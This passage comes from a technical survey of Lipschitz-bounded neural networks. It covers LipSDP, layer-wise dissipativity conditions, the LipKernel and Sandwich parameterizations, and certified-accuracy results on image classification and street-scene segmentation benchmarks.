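All of these losses are for classifiers. A policy that outputs continuous commands has no margin to enlarge, so the choice of L, rather than the offset and temperature, sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

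## Tighter bounds by analysing layers together

If every layer has a bound of 1, the network can't include layers that amplify, even when later layers cancel the amplification. *LipKernel*, by Pauli, Wang, Manchester and Allgöwer, demonstrates the cost with a network that has one input, two neurons and one output:

f(x) = W₂ · tanh(W₁x + b) − 0.5, with W₁ = (−1, −1)ᵀ, b = (−1, 1)ᵀ and W₂ = (−1, 1).

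The activation tanh is an S-shaped curve whose slope lies between 0 and 1. With these weights, f stays within 0.09 of the cosine curve between −π/2 and π/2. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

Yet the network is 1-Lipschitz. A small input change d changes the input of both neurons by −d. If the tanh curve has slope s₁ at the first neuron and s₂ at the second, the output changes by (s₁ − s₂) · d. Both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1.

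Dividing both weight matrices by √2 gives each a spectral norm of 1, but then the output changes by only (s₁ − s₂) · d/2. The network can no longer follow the cosine, whose slope reaches 1 and −1. Extra hidden neurons don't help, because the steepest rise and the steepest fall of such a network add up to at most 1 as long as both matrices have spectral norms of at most 1.

A loose bound can also cause a safe controller to fail a stability test. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability for the plant x′ = 0.5x + u if the policy's Lipschitz constant L is below 0.5. Multiplying the two-neuron network's output by 0.45 gives a policy with a true constant below 0.45, but the policy fails the test if we use its product bound of 0.9.

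### The slope inequality

With more neurons and layers, nobody can try all combinations of slopes. The usual method replaces each activation with an inequality. Suppose an activation's input changes by v and its output by z. If the slope is always between 0 and 1, z lies between 0 and v, so

z · (v − z) ≥ 0.

For example, when the input of a ReLU rises from −1 to 2, v is 3, z is 2 and the product is 2. The inequality holds for ReLU and tanh alike, and it is enough to prove the bound for the two-neuron network:

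1. The input changes by d, so both neurons' inputs change by −d. Let p and q be the changes in the neurons' outputs. The network's output then changes by q − p.
2. The slope inequality gives p(−d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0.
3. Adding the two and doubling gives −2d(p + q) − 2p² − 2q² ≥ 0.
4. Since 2p² + 2q² equals (p + q)² + (q − p)², this rearranges to (q − p)² ≤ d² − (d + p + q)².

The right-hand side is at most d², so the output never changes by more than the input.

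### LipSDP

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab and colleagues turned this argument into a method for networks of any depth, which they call LipSDP. For one hidden layer, it multiplies each neuron's slope inequality by a positive number, its multiplier, and looks for multipliers that satisfy

L² · ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 · (weighted sum of all the products z · (v − z))

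for every input change Δx and every combination of neuron changes z. Here Δy is the output change. The sum on the right is never negative for a real network, so neither is the left-hand side, and L is a valid bound.

Both sides are quadratic in Δx and z, so the condition holds exactly when the symmetric matrix with block rows (L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂) has no negative eigenvalue. Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The condition is a linear matrix inequality in L² and Λ, so a standard solver can find the smallest L² that satisfies it.

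For the two-neuron network with L = 1 and Λ = I, all nine entries of the matrix are 1, and its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. Eliminating the input change leaves a smaller condition, that 2I − W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. W₂ᵀW₂ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W₁W₁ᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). They sum to 2I, so the difference is zero and the condition holds with no margin.

The original paper also proposed a more accurate version, but it was wrong. It added inequalities for pairs of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons use the same activation function. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved it in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with the same two-neuron network. Both neurons' inputs always change by the same amount, so the pair inequality implies that their outputs do too. The network's output would then be constant, but it actually follows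 a cosine.

They also gave a counterexample with two ReLUs. Raising one ReLU's input from −1.5 to 0 leaves its output unchanged, while raising the other's input from 0 to 1 raises its output by 1. The inputs' changes differ by 0.5 and the outputs' changes by −1, so the pair's product is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, which is negative. Wang and Manchester (2023) explain in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that two neurons with the same activation function can start from different points on its curve, so equal input changes can cause different output changes.

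The two versions without pairs remain valid. One uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, and the other uses a single multiplier for each layer. Fazlyab and colleagues used these versions in their comparison on networks trained on MNIST, so the error doesn't affect the tight bounds they reported there.

The main limitation is computing time. With one multiplier per neuron, the solver took 5 seconds for a network with 500 hidden neurons and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces. But they then multiplied the bounds of the pieces, which brings back part of the looseness that analysing layers together removes.

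They suggested treating a convolutional network as a large fully connected one. A single layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 image then has 65,536 neurons, far more than their solver handled at once. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes faster solvers but still calls LipSDP-based methods much less scalable than the product bound.

### Dissipative layers

LipSDP's large inequality can be split into one condition per layer, the layer-by-layer weighting condition described earlier. A layer that satisfies it is dissipative, a term from control theory for systems that can't release more energy than they receive:

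‖Δy‖_X ≤ ‖Δu‖_X₋.

Here Δu and Δy are the changes in the layer's input and output, and X₋ and X are the weighting matrices it shares with the previous and next layers. A fully connected layer with weights W and an activation is dissipative if, for some Λ, the matrix with block rows (X₋, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − X) has no negative eigenvalue. The last layer has no activation, so the condition is only that X₋ − WᵀQW has no negative eigenvalue, where Q is the weighting of the network's output.

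In the two-neuron network, X₋ and Q are both 1, and X has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The weighted length of the hidden change (p, q) is then |p − q|, the only part of it that the second layer uses. The two conditions are

d² − (p − q)² ≥ 0 and (p − q)² − (output change)² ≥ 0.

When they are added, (p − q)² cancels and leaves the bound of 1. In a deeper network, every intermediate term cancels in the same way, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. (This X gives some changes a length of zero, whereas the theorem in *LipKernel* requires positive lengths. Any L slightly above 1 allows such an X.)

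An ordinary Lipschitz bound encloses the possible changes in each layer's output in a circle, while a weighting matrix encloses them in an ellipse. For one small network with two neurons in each layer, *LipKernel* reports a bound of almost 2 with circles and 1 with ellipses.

For fully connected networks, splitting the large inequality into smaller ones for each layer does not loosen the bound. Most blocks of the large matrix are zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. By a theorem that Wang and Manchester use in their proof, a matrix with this pattern has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices, one per layer, that also have none.

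### Weights that always satisfy the inequality

The inequality is easy to check for given weights but harder to enforce during training. In their 2020 paper, Pauli and colleagues alternated between ordinary training and a correction step that solves a semidefinite program, the type of optimization problem LipSDP uses. According to Wang and Manchester, such methods already become a bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons.

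A direct parameterization avoids the solver by computing the weights from freely trained numbers with a formula that always satisfies the inequality. For a fully connected layer, the formula uses an extended Cayley transform of two free matrices, Y and Z:

M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M), V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

For any Y and Z, UᵀU + VᵀV is the identity matrix. Let Γ be a diagonal matrix of free positive numbers, and let G₋ be a matrix from the previous layer with G₋ᵀG₋ = X₋. The layer's weights W and the matrix G for the next layer are

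W = √2 · Γ⁻¹VᵀG₋ and G = √2 · UΓ.

With Λ = Γ² and X = GᵀG, the layer condition requires only that 2Γ(I − UᵀU − VᵀV)Γ has no negative eigenvalue. This matrix is always zero, so the condition always holds. A larger V gives the layer larger weights but makes U smaller, so the next layer's weights are multiplied by a smaller G.

The formula can produce the two-neuron network. The first layer starts with G₋ = 1, because the bound is to be 1.

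1. Choose Γ = I, Y = 0 and Z = (−0.71, −0.71). Then V equals Z and W₁ = (−1, −1)ᵀ.
2. G has the rows (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).
3. The last layer's formula is W₂ = VᵀG, with its own V. Choosing V = (−0.71, 0.71)ᵀ gives W₂ = (−1, 1).

Both weight matrices have a norm of √2, but the formula guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the whole network. Wang and Manchester prove that the formula can produce every fully connected network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality.

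### A convolution as a system with memory

The formula is impractical when the convolution is written as a full matrix, because the matrix grows with the image. *LipKernel* avoids this by describing the convolution as a state-space model, as used in control engineering. Here, the model is a small system that moves along the image and stores the last few pixels.

Take the earlier kernel (1, −1), which subtracts from each pixel u[i] its left-hand neighbour. The memory m[i] holds that neighbour, so the output is y[i] = u[i] − m[i] and the next memory is m[i+1] = u[i]. If the memory starts at zero, the row (3, 5, 5, 2) gives the output (3, 2, 0, −3). In general, the system is

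m[i+1] = A·m[i] + B·u[i] and y[i] = C·m[i] + D·u[i] + b.

A and B only move pixel values through the memory, so all their entries are 0 or 1. C and D contain the kernel's weights.

A bound for one step can now cover the whole row. In the example, assign the memory an energy of 2m².

1. The output satisfies y² = (u − m)² ≤ 2u² + 2m².
2. The new memory is u, so this is the same as 4u² − y² ≥ 2 · (new memory)² − 2 · (old memory)².
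3. Add this up along the row. The right-hand side telescopes to the energy left in the memory at the end, which can't be negative.

The sum of the squared outputs is therefore at most four times the sum of the squared inputs. This gives L = 2, which is the kernel's exact spectral norm on long rows. The proof holds for rows of any length.

With several channels, a matrix P defines the energy of the memory, and the condition for each step is

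‖Δu‖²_X₋ − ‖Δy‖²_X ≥ ‖new Δm‖²_P − ‖old Δm‖²_P,

where Δm is the change in the memory. Together with the slope inequality for the activation, this becomes a linear matrix inequality in P, X₋, X and Λ. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2023), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation for 1d Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this approach to compute bounds for networks that process one-dimensional signals, such as recordings over time.

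### Images need two memories

An image has two directions, so *LipKernel* uses the Roesser model, which has a separate memory for each. As the system moves along a row, the horizontal memory holds the last few pixels, and the vertical memory carries partial sums down from the rows above.

For a 2×2 kernel and one channel, the horizontal memory holds the pixel to the left. The system computes two weighted sums of this pixel and the current one. It adds the first to the value stored in the vertical memory from the row above, which gives the output at the current position, and it stores the second in the vertical memory for the row below. The output is therefore the sum of the same four products as in an ordinary convolution.

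This system uses only pixels to the left and above. Kernels in practice usually extend equally in all directions, but centring the kernel only shifts the output image.

The size of the state-space inequality depends on the kernel size and the number of channels, but not on the image size. With a 3×3 kernel and 64 channels, each memory has 2 × 64 = 128 entries, and the matrix has 128 + 128 + 64 + 64 = 384 rows. The corresponding matrix for an unrolled 32×32 image would have 131,072 rows.

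### From free numbers to a kernel

For convolutions, the formula for the weights needs an additional step to find a suitable P. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, solved this for one-dimensional signals. They compute P as the inverse of a matrix T that satisfies the Lyapunov equation

T − ATAᵀ = BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI,

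where H is a free matrix and ε is here a tiny positive number. The solution is the sum of the terms Aᵏ(BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since A moves every pixel out of the memory after a few steps, Aᵏ soon becomes zero and the sum is finite.

For a single-channel kernel with two weights, the equation is 1/P = 1/X₋ + H² + ε. We set X₋ = 1 and H = 1, and ignore ε.

1. P is 0.5. The energy condition leaves a factor of √P = 0.71 for the weight on the old pixel and √(X₋ − P) = 0.71 for the weight on the current one.
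2. The Cayley transform of Z = (−0.29, 0.29)ᵀ gives V = (−0.5, 0.5)ᵀ and U = 0.71.
3. With Γ = 0.5, each weight is √2/0.5 times its entry of V times 0.71. The old pixel gets −1 and the current pixel gets 1, so the kernel is (1, −1).
4. The layer passes on G = √2 · 0.71 · 0.5 = 0.5.

This layer has a spectral norm of 2, and the factor of 0.5 in the next layer offsets this. If Γ were 1, the kernel would be (0.5, −0.5) and G would be 1.

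Pauli and colleagues tested the one-dimensional method on networks that sort heartbeat recordings into five classes. The last column shows the steepest slope that a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Network | Test accuracy | Proven bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
| Penalty on large weights | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 |
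| Limit of 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Limit of 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| Limit of 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

A limit of 50 reduced the proven bound to less than a third of its original value with almost no loss of accuracy. The network with a limit of 10 was about as accurate as the one with the weight penalty, and its bound was less than a third as large. Even for the limited networks, the proven bound was 2.3 to 3 times the steepest slope found. Some of this gap may be because the search missed steeper slopes.

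Two-dimensional Lyapunov equations have no general solution. *LipKernel* solves the equation for convolutions by using the fact that the horizontal memory doesn't depend on the vertical one. A 3×3 kernel takes the following steps:

1. Take G₋ from the previous layer. For the first layer, it is L times the identity, or a factor of the input weighting R.
2. Train the six kernel positions that act on the two rows above without any constraint.
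3. Solve the Lyapunov equation for the horizontal memory and then for the vertical one. The two solutions give P.
4. Compute a diagonal matrix Γ that is large enough for the inequality to be satisfiable. Its entries include sums of absolute values, much like those in AOL.
5. Apply the Cayley transform to two more free matrices. V determines the remaining three kernel positions, which act on the current row.
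6. Compute G from U and Γ, and pass it on to the next layer.

The values in the six unconstrained positions can't violate the bound, because if training makes them larger, Γ grows and G shrinks, which shrinks the next layer's weights. The matrices P, U and V are no longer needed after training, so the result is an ordinary kernel that standard software can run.

### Pooling, stride and zero padding

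Zero padding needs no extra work, since starting both memories at zero has the same effect as surrounding the image with zeros.

Average pooling is a linear map with a known Lipschitz constant, so the method divides G by that constant. If a layer averages non-overlapping 2×2 blocks, the constant is 1/2, so G doubles and the next layer's weights can be twice as large.

Max-pooling is nonlinear and requires a diagonal X, so the weighted length can no longer account for cancellation between channels. In the two-neuron network, the off-diagonal entries of X represent this cancellation. With a diagonal X, the best provable bound would return to the product bound of 2. Overlapping patches also raise the constant of max-pooling above 1. With 3×3 patches spaced two pixels apart, one bright pixel can be the maximum of four patches, so the constant is √4 = 2.

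A layer with a stride of 2 computes an output only at every second position in each direction. Its state-space model has a different pattern, which may fix some entries of the otherwise free matrices at zero. The rest of the construction stays the same.

### The Sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester introduced the formula for fully connected layers in their 2023 paper, and *LipKernel* uses an equivalent one. They also group the same calculations into a new type of layer:

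output = √2 · UΓ · σ(√2 · Γ⁻¹Vᵀ · input + b),

where σ is the activation. They call it a Sandwich layer, since the activation lies between two linear maps. It contains the matrix G = √2 · UΓ that *LipKernel* would multiply into the next layer's weights. Each Sandwich layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ordinary distance, and a programmer can stack them without passing matrices between layers.

Wang and Manchester tested how much of the permitted slope different designs can use by training networks with eight hidden layers to fit a square wave. The wave jumps between 0 and 1, so the best fit has the maximum permitted slope at each jump. The table shows the steepest slope found as a percentage of the imposed bound.

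| Imposed bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With a bound of 1, the individual AOL, orthogonal and Sandwich layers all came within 1% of their own bounds. The AOL and orthogonal networks therefore fell short of the overall bound because their layers didn't reach their maximum slopes in matching directions. When Wang and Manchester wrote the Sandwich network in the usual form, with one weight matrix per layer, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9, although the proven bound was 1. The test used a curve with a single input, so the percentages may be quite different for image networks.

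For convolutions, the Sandwich layer works in the Fourier domain, like the Cayley layer in the previous section, and applies the formula at each frequency. A 32×32 image has 1,024 frequencies, but symmetry reduces the number of matrix inversions to 544 per layer. The activation has to act on pixels, so each layer transforms the image to the Fourier domain and back twice.

*LipKernel* produces a small kernel that works for any image size, whereas an equivalent kernel for a Sandwich layer is as large as the image. The Sandwich layer also needs circular padding, and its published code accepts only image sizes that are powers of two. Sandwich is slightly more accurate on MNIST.

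### What the inequalities leave out

The biases don't appear in any of these inequalities, so each bound has to hold for all possible biases. The true constant of the two-neuron network is about 0.93, because with biases of −1 and 1, neither tanh is completely flat where the other is steepest. If both biases were zero, the neurons would cancel exactly and the output would never change. The inequality would still give a bound of 1. That is the best possible bound for these weights if the biases can be anything, because biases of −5 and 5 make the steepest slope almost exactly 1.

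Even with the biases ignored, the bound may be too large. The slope inequality lets each neuron's slope vary independently between 0 and 1. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, finding the worst combination of slopes means maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube. Scaman and Virmaux used this problem in their hardness proof. LipSDP computes only an upper bound on the maximum, which is why it can be much faster than an exact method.

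A direct parameterization can therefore produce only some of the networks that satisfy a given Lipschitz bound. *LipKernel* notes that describing all of them is NP-hard. For its convolutional layers, it proves that every kernel the formula produces satisfies the inequality, but it does not prove that the formula can produce every kernel that satisfies the inequality.

The slope inequality also excludes some useful activations. GroupSort doesn't satisfy it because each GroupSort output depends on several inputs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) addresses activations that don't satisfy the inequality. Designers who want to use *LipKernel* or Sandwich layers as published are limited to activations such as ReLU and tanh, which act on one number at a time.

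## Accuracy and certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Researchers compare Lipschitz-bounded networks mainly on standard image classification benchmarks. They usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy at one or more perturbation sizes ε. For CIFAR-10, the usual sizes are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

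### The highest certified scores

In their 2026 comparison of deterministic certificates, Hu and colleagues report the highest scores for their own LipNeXt, which uses shifts instead of convolutions. Its closest competitor is BRONet (Lai et al., 2025), whose block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers flip the sign of the part of a vector that lies in a learned subspace. The table shows scores on CIFAR-10. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

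| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
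| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest LipNeXt is about as accurate on unaltered images as the ordinary 18-layer residual network that Chiron and colleagues trained without generated images, which reached 93.0%. Its certified accuracy is higher than BRONet's by 3.4 percentage points at the smallest radius and 1.3 at the largest, and it has 7.5 times as many parameters. Among networks trained without generated images, the older AOL network still certifies the most images at radius 108/255, but it misclassifies more than a quarter of unaltered images.

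ImageNet is much harder, because its photographs are larger and the usual test has 1,000 classes.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues describe this as a 3% improvement over earlier work. LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet uses no generated images, but by only 0.5 points when it does. LipNeXt might also improve with such images.

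The largest LipNeXt trained separately for ε = 1, a radius more common in research on randomized smoothing, certifies 22.4% of the images. The best earlier result in the LipNeXt paper's table is 14.2%, from LiResNet, which has only 51 million parameters. Training for the larger radius reduces LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. A change of size ε = 1, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, still alters each value by less than one grey level.

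### Layer type, size and data

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the networks also differ in size and training. In 2024, Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert therefore compared 1-Lipschitz layers systematically for memory use, speed and certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues refer readers to that comparison instead of ranking the layers, since the best choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the desired radius. They repeat its finding that residual layers such as CPL and SLL improve performance.

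The choice of layer seems to matter less than the rest of the training setup. Hu and colleagues reproduce scores from Lai and colleagues for seven ways of bounding a network, including Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRO. The networks have 59 to 83 million parameters, and all trained with generated images. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 range from 76.4% to 78.3%, a spread of about 2 points. The Cayley network scores 77.7%, while an earlier one with 21 million parameters and no generated images scored 61.4%, so size, training methods and data added about 16 points with the same type of layer.

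Enlarging a network doesn't always raise its certified accuracy. Without generated images in training, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the robustness a network learns from too few training images doesn't carry over to new ones. With generated images, enlarging the network from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every score.

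An experiment on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes varied width and depth separately and measured certified accuracy at ε = 1. Doubling the number of channels, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and a second doubling raised it to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. With 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 percentage points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

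Generated images help most at large radii. They added 6.0 points to the certified accuracy of the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. On ImageNet, they added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. If this means percentage points, increasing the set from 50,000 to 400,000 images would add about 15 points, and another 15 would require a total of 3.2 million images. The rate may be quite different for images from a vehicle's camera, since images of one road vary less than photographs of ten kinds of objects.

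Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely. They cite a related result for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images and gives no proof of robustness. The best such network for CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. By extrapolation, reaching a plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

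### The trade between the bound and accuracy

A smaller Lipschitz bound L lowers the margin a certificate requires but makes the training images harder to fit. Chiron and colleagues trained the same 18-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, at the larger perturbation size of 0.5.

| L | Clean | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
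|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| No limit | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |

A certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2 · L. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 is enough, but the network misclassifies 37% of the unaltered images, and these can't count toward certified accuracy. With L = 128, the required margin is 25.6, and training stops enlarging the margins long before they reach that size. The highest certified accuracy in the table is at L = 4.

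The network with L = 128 has almost no certificates at 0.14, yet it correctly classifies a third of the images under an attack of size 0.5, while the unconstrained network is almost always wrong. A loose bound can therefore make a network much more robust than its certificates show.

An adversarially trained network reached 87.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.9% under AutoAttack, more than any of the Lipschitz-bounded networks. However, 61.9% is only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

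Chiron and colleagues also propose a way to choose L automatically. After every pass through the training data, they compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images, then lower L if the network is overconfident or raise L if it is underconfident. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L always settled near 35 on CIFAR-10, with a spread of less than 3%. The resulting network has well-calibrated confidence, but it certifies only about a quarter to a third of the test images at 36/255. Adding an offset to the loss raised this share to 63.1% and reduced clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%. The method needs class probabilities, so it can't choose L for a policy that outputs steering angles.

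When L is chosen automatically, training on less data can raise certified accuracy, the reverse of the usual effect. Reducing the training set from 50,000 to 10,000 images lowered the chosen L from 34.7 to 15.7. Certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%. This doesn't contradict Prach and Lampert's finding, because the smaller training set also led to a different compromise between accuracy and robustness.

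### LipKernel on handwritten digits

The published accuracy tests of LipKernel are much smaller. *LipKernel* compares different layers on MNIST digits enlarged to 32×32 pixels, using two architectures that each have two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Every network trained for 20 passes through the data, and the scores are averages over three random initializations.

The table shows the architecture without pooling, which uses a stride of 2 to shrink the image. The attack in the last column is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the loss and moves it back whenever it gets farther than ε from the original.

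| Layers | L | Clean | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 | Under attack, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 60.4% |
| Sandwich | 1 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 72.0% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 67.2% |
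| LipKernel | 2 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Orthogonal | 4 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% | 46.0% |
| Sandwich | 4 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 54.0% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 39.7% |

With L = 1, the LipKernel network's clean accuracy is 2.0 points higher than the orthogonal network's, and its certified accuracy at the largest radius is 4.3 points higher. This fits the theory that linking the conditions of neighbouring layers wastes less of the permitted slope. With L = 4, the difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 0.1 points. Sandwich is slightly better than LipKernel throughout. At a radius of 108/255, all three designs certify the most images with L = 2, so the tightest bound isn't the best here too.

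*LipKernel* compares its layers with AOL in the architecture with average pooling. The last column gives the steepest slope that a search found in the trained network.

| Layers | L | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1 | 88.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.93 |
| LipKernel | 1 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% | 0.76 |
| AOL | 2 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 85.9% | 80.4% | 1.72 |
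| LipKernel | 2 | 94.9% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 77.8% | 1.31 |
| AOL | 4 | 95.9% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 76.3% | 2.94 |
| LipKernel | 4 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% | 2.46 |

LipKernel has higher accuracy under attack than AOL at Lipschitz bounds of 1 and 2, but the paper's claim of "significantly better robustness" than orthogonal and AOL layers at these bounds is too strong for the certified scores. At L = 2, AOL certifies 80.4% of the images at the largest radius and LipKernel certifies 77.8%. At L = 1, the two are practically equal.

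At L = 2, the steepest slope found in the LipKernel network is 66% of the bound, compared with 86% for AOL. LipKernel's certificates therefore probably understate its robustness by more than AOL's do, which may explain its lower certified scores.

The unconstrained network's 59.6% accuracy under attack is suspiciously high. On these images, ε = 3 is enough to change every pixel by about 24 grey levels. Szegedy et al. and Tsuzuku et al. typically needed distances of only about 1 to 2 to fool ordinary networks. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Chiron et al.'s unconstrained CIFAR-10 network to 0.3% at ε = 0.5, although photographs may be easier to attack than digits.

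The unconstrained network's accuracy also falls only slightly as the attack grows, from 69.5% at ε = 1 to 61.9% at ε = 2 and 59.6% at ε = 3. A search found slopes of up to 222 in this network, so changes much smaller than these should be able to alter its scores a lot. The attack probably misses many of them, possibly because the usual loss is almost flat when the correct class is far ahead, which gives little guidance to a method that follows the loss's slope.

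The attack column therefore doesn't show that the unconstrained network is as robust as the LipKernel network with L = 2, which scores 58.9%.

MNIST is also an easy test, and the advantage of joint conditions may not carry over to larger images. The closest evidence comes from Sandwich layers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32×32 photographs. According to Hu and colleagues, a Sandwich network with 26 million parameters certifies 35.3% of the images at a radius of 36/255. This is 6 percentage points more than a Cayley network of similar size, but 9 points less than the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters.

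### Why class labels are a poor test for steering

High certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that a network with the same Lipschitz bound can estimate a position precisely. A classifier should give a car the same label when the car moves sideways in the image, but a steering network's estimate of the lane's position must change when the lane moves.

The radii are also so small that brightening a colour photograph by a single grey level exceeds the most common one.

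Benchmarks count each image separately, whereas a vehicle's camera records thousands of similar images in a row. Suppose a network certifies 95% of the images from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. In one minute, 90 images have no certificate. If they are spread evenly, many certified images follow each one, and the vehicle may recover from a wrong command. If they all come from one stretch of wet road, the vehicle drives for three seconds without a guarantee. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. The benchmarks in this section also don't let the network's output affect the next image.

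### Certificates for every pixel

Semantic segmentation is closer to what a robot needs. It assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel, so a steering program can work out where the road is. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a Lipschitz-bounded version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network for this task. Their certificate limits how many pixels can change class:

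1. Each pixel has its own class scores and margin M, so it has its own certified radius M/(√2 · L).
2. The bound L · ε applies to the scores of all pixels together. An attack that changes several pixels has to divide this limit among them. Pixels with radii r₁, r₂ and so on can all change only if r₁² + r₂² + … is at most ε².
3. Sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares, starting with the smallest. The number of pixels that fit within ε² is the most that any attack of size ε can change.

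For example, suppose three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, and ε is 0.1. Each could change by itself. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.01, which is ε², so at most two pixels can change together.

In a large image, even tiny radii are useful. If every pixel of a 1024×1024 image has a radius of 0.001, an attack of size 0.1 can change at most 10,000 of them, or about 1% of the image.

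Massena and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and compared it with SegCertify, a version of randomized smoothing for segmentation. The table shows the share of pixels in an image whose predicted class is both correct and certified, averaged over images. SegCertify's certificates hold with 99.9% probability. Its scores come from only 100 images because it is slow.

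| Method | ε | Certified pixel accuracy | Runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.1 | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 53.5% | 60 | 60 seconds |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 seconds |
| Lipschitz bound | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
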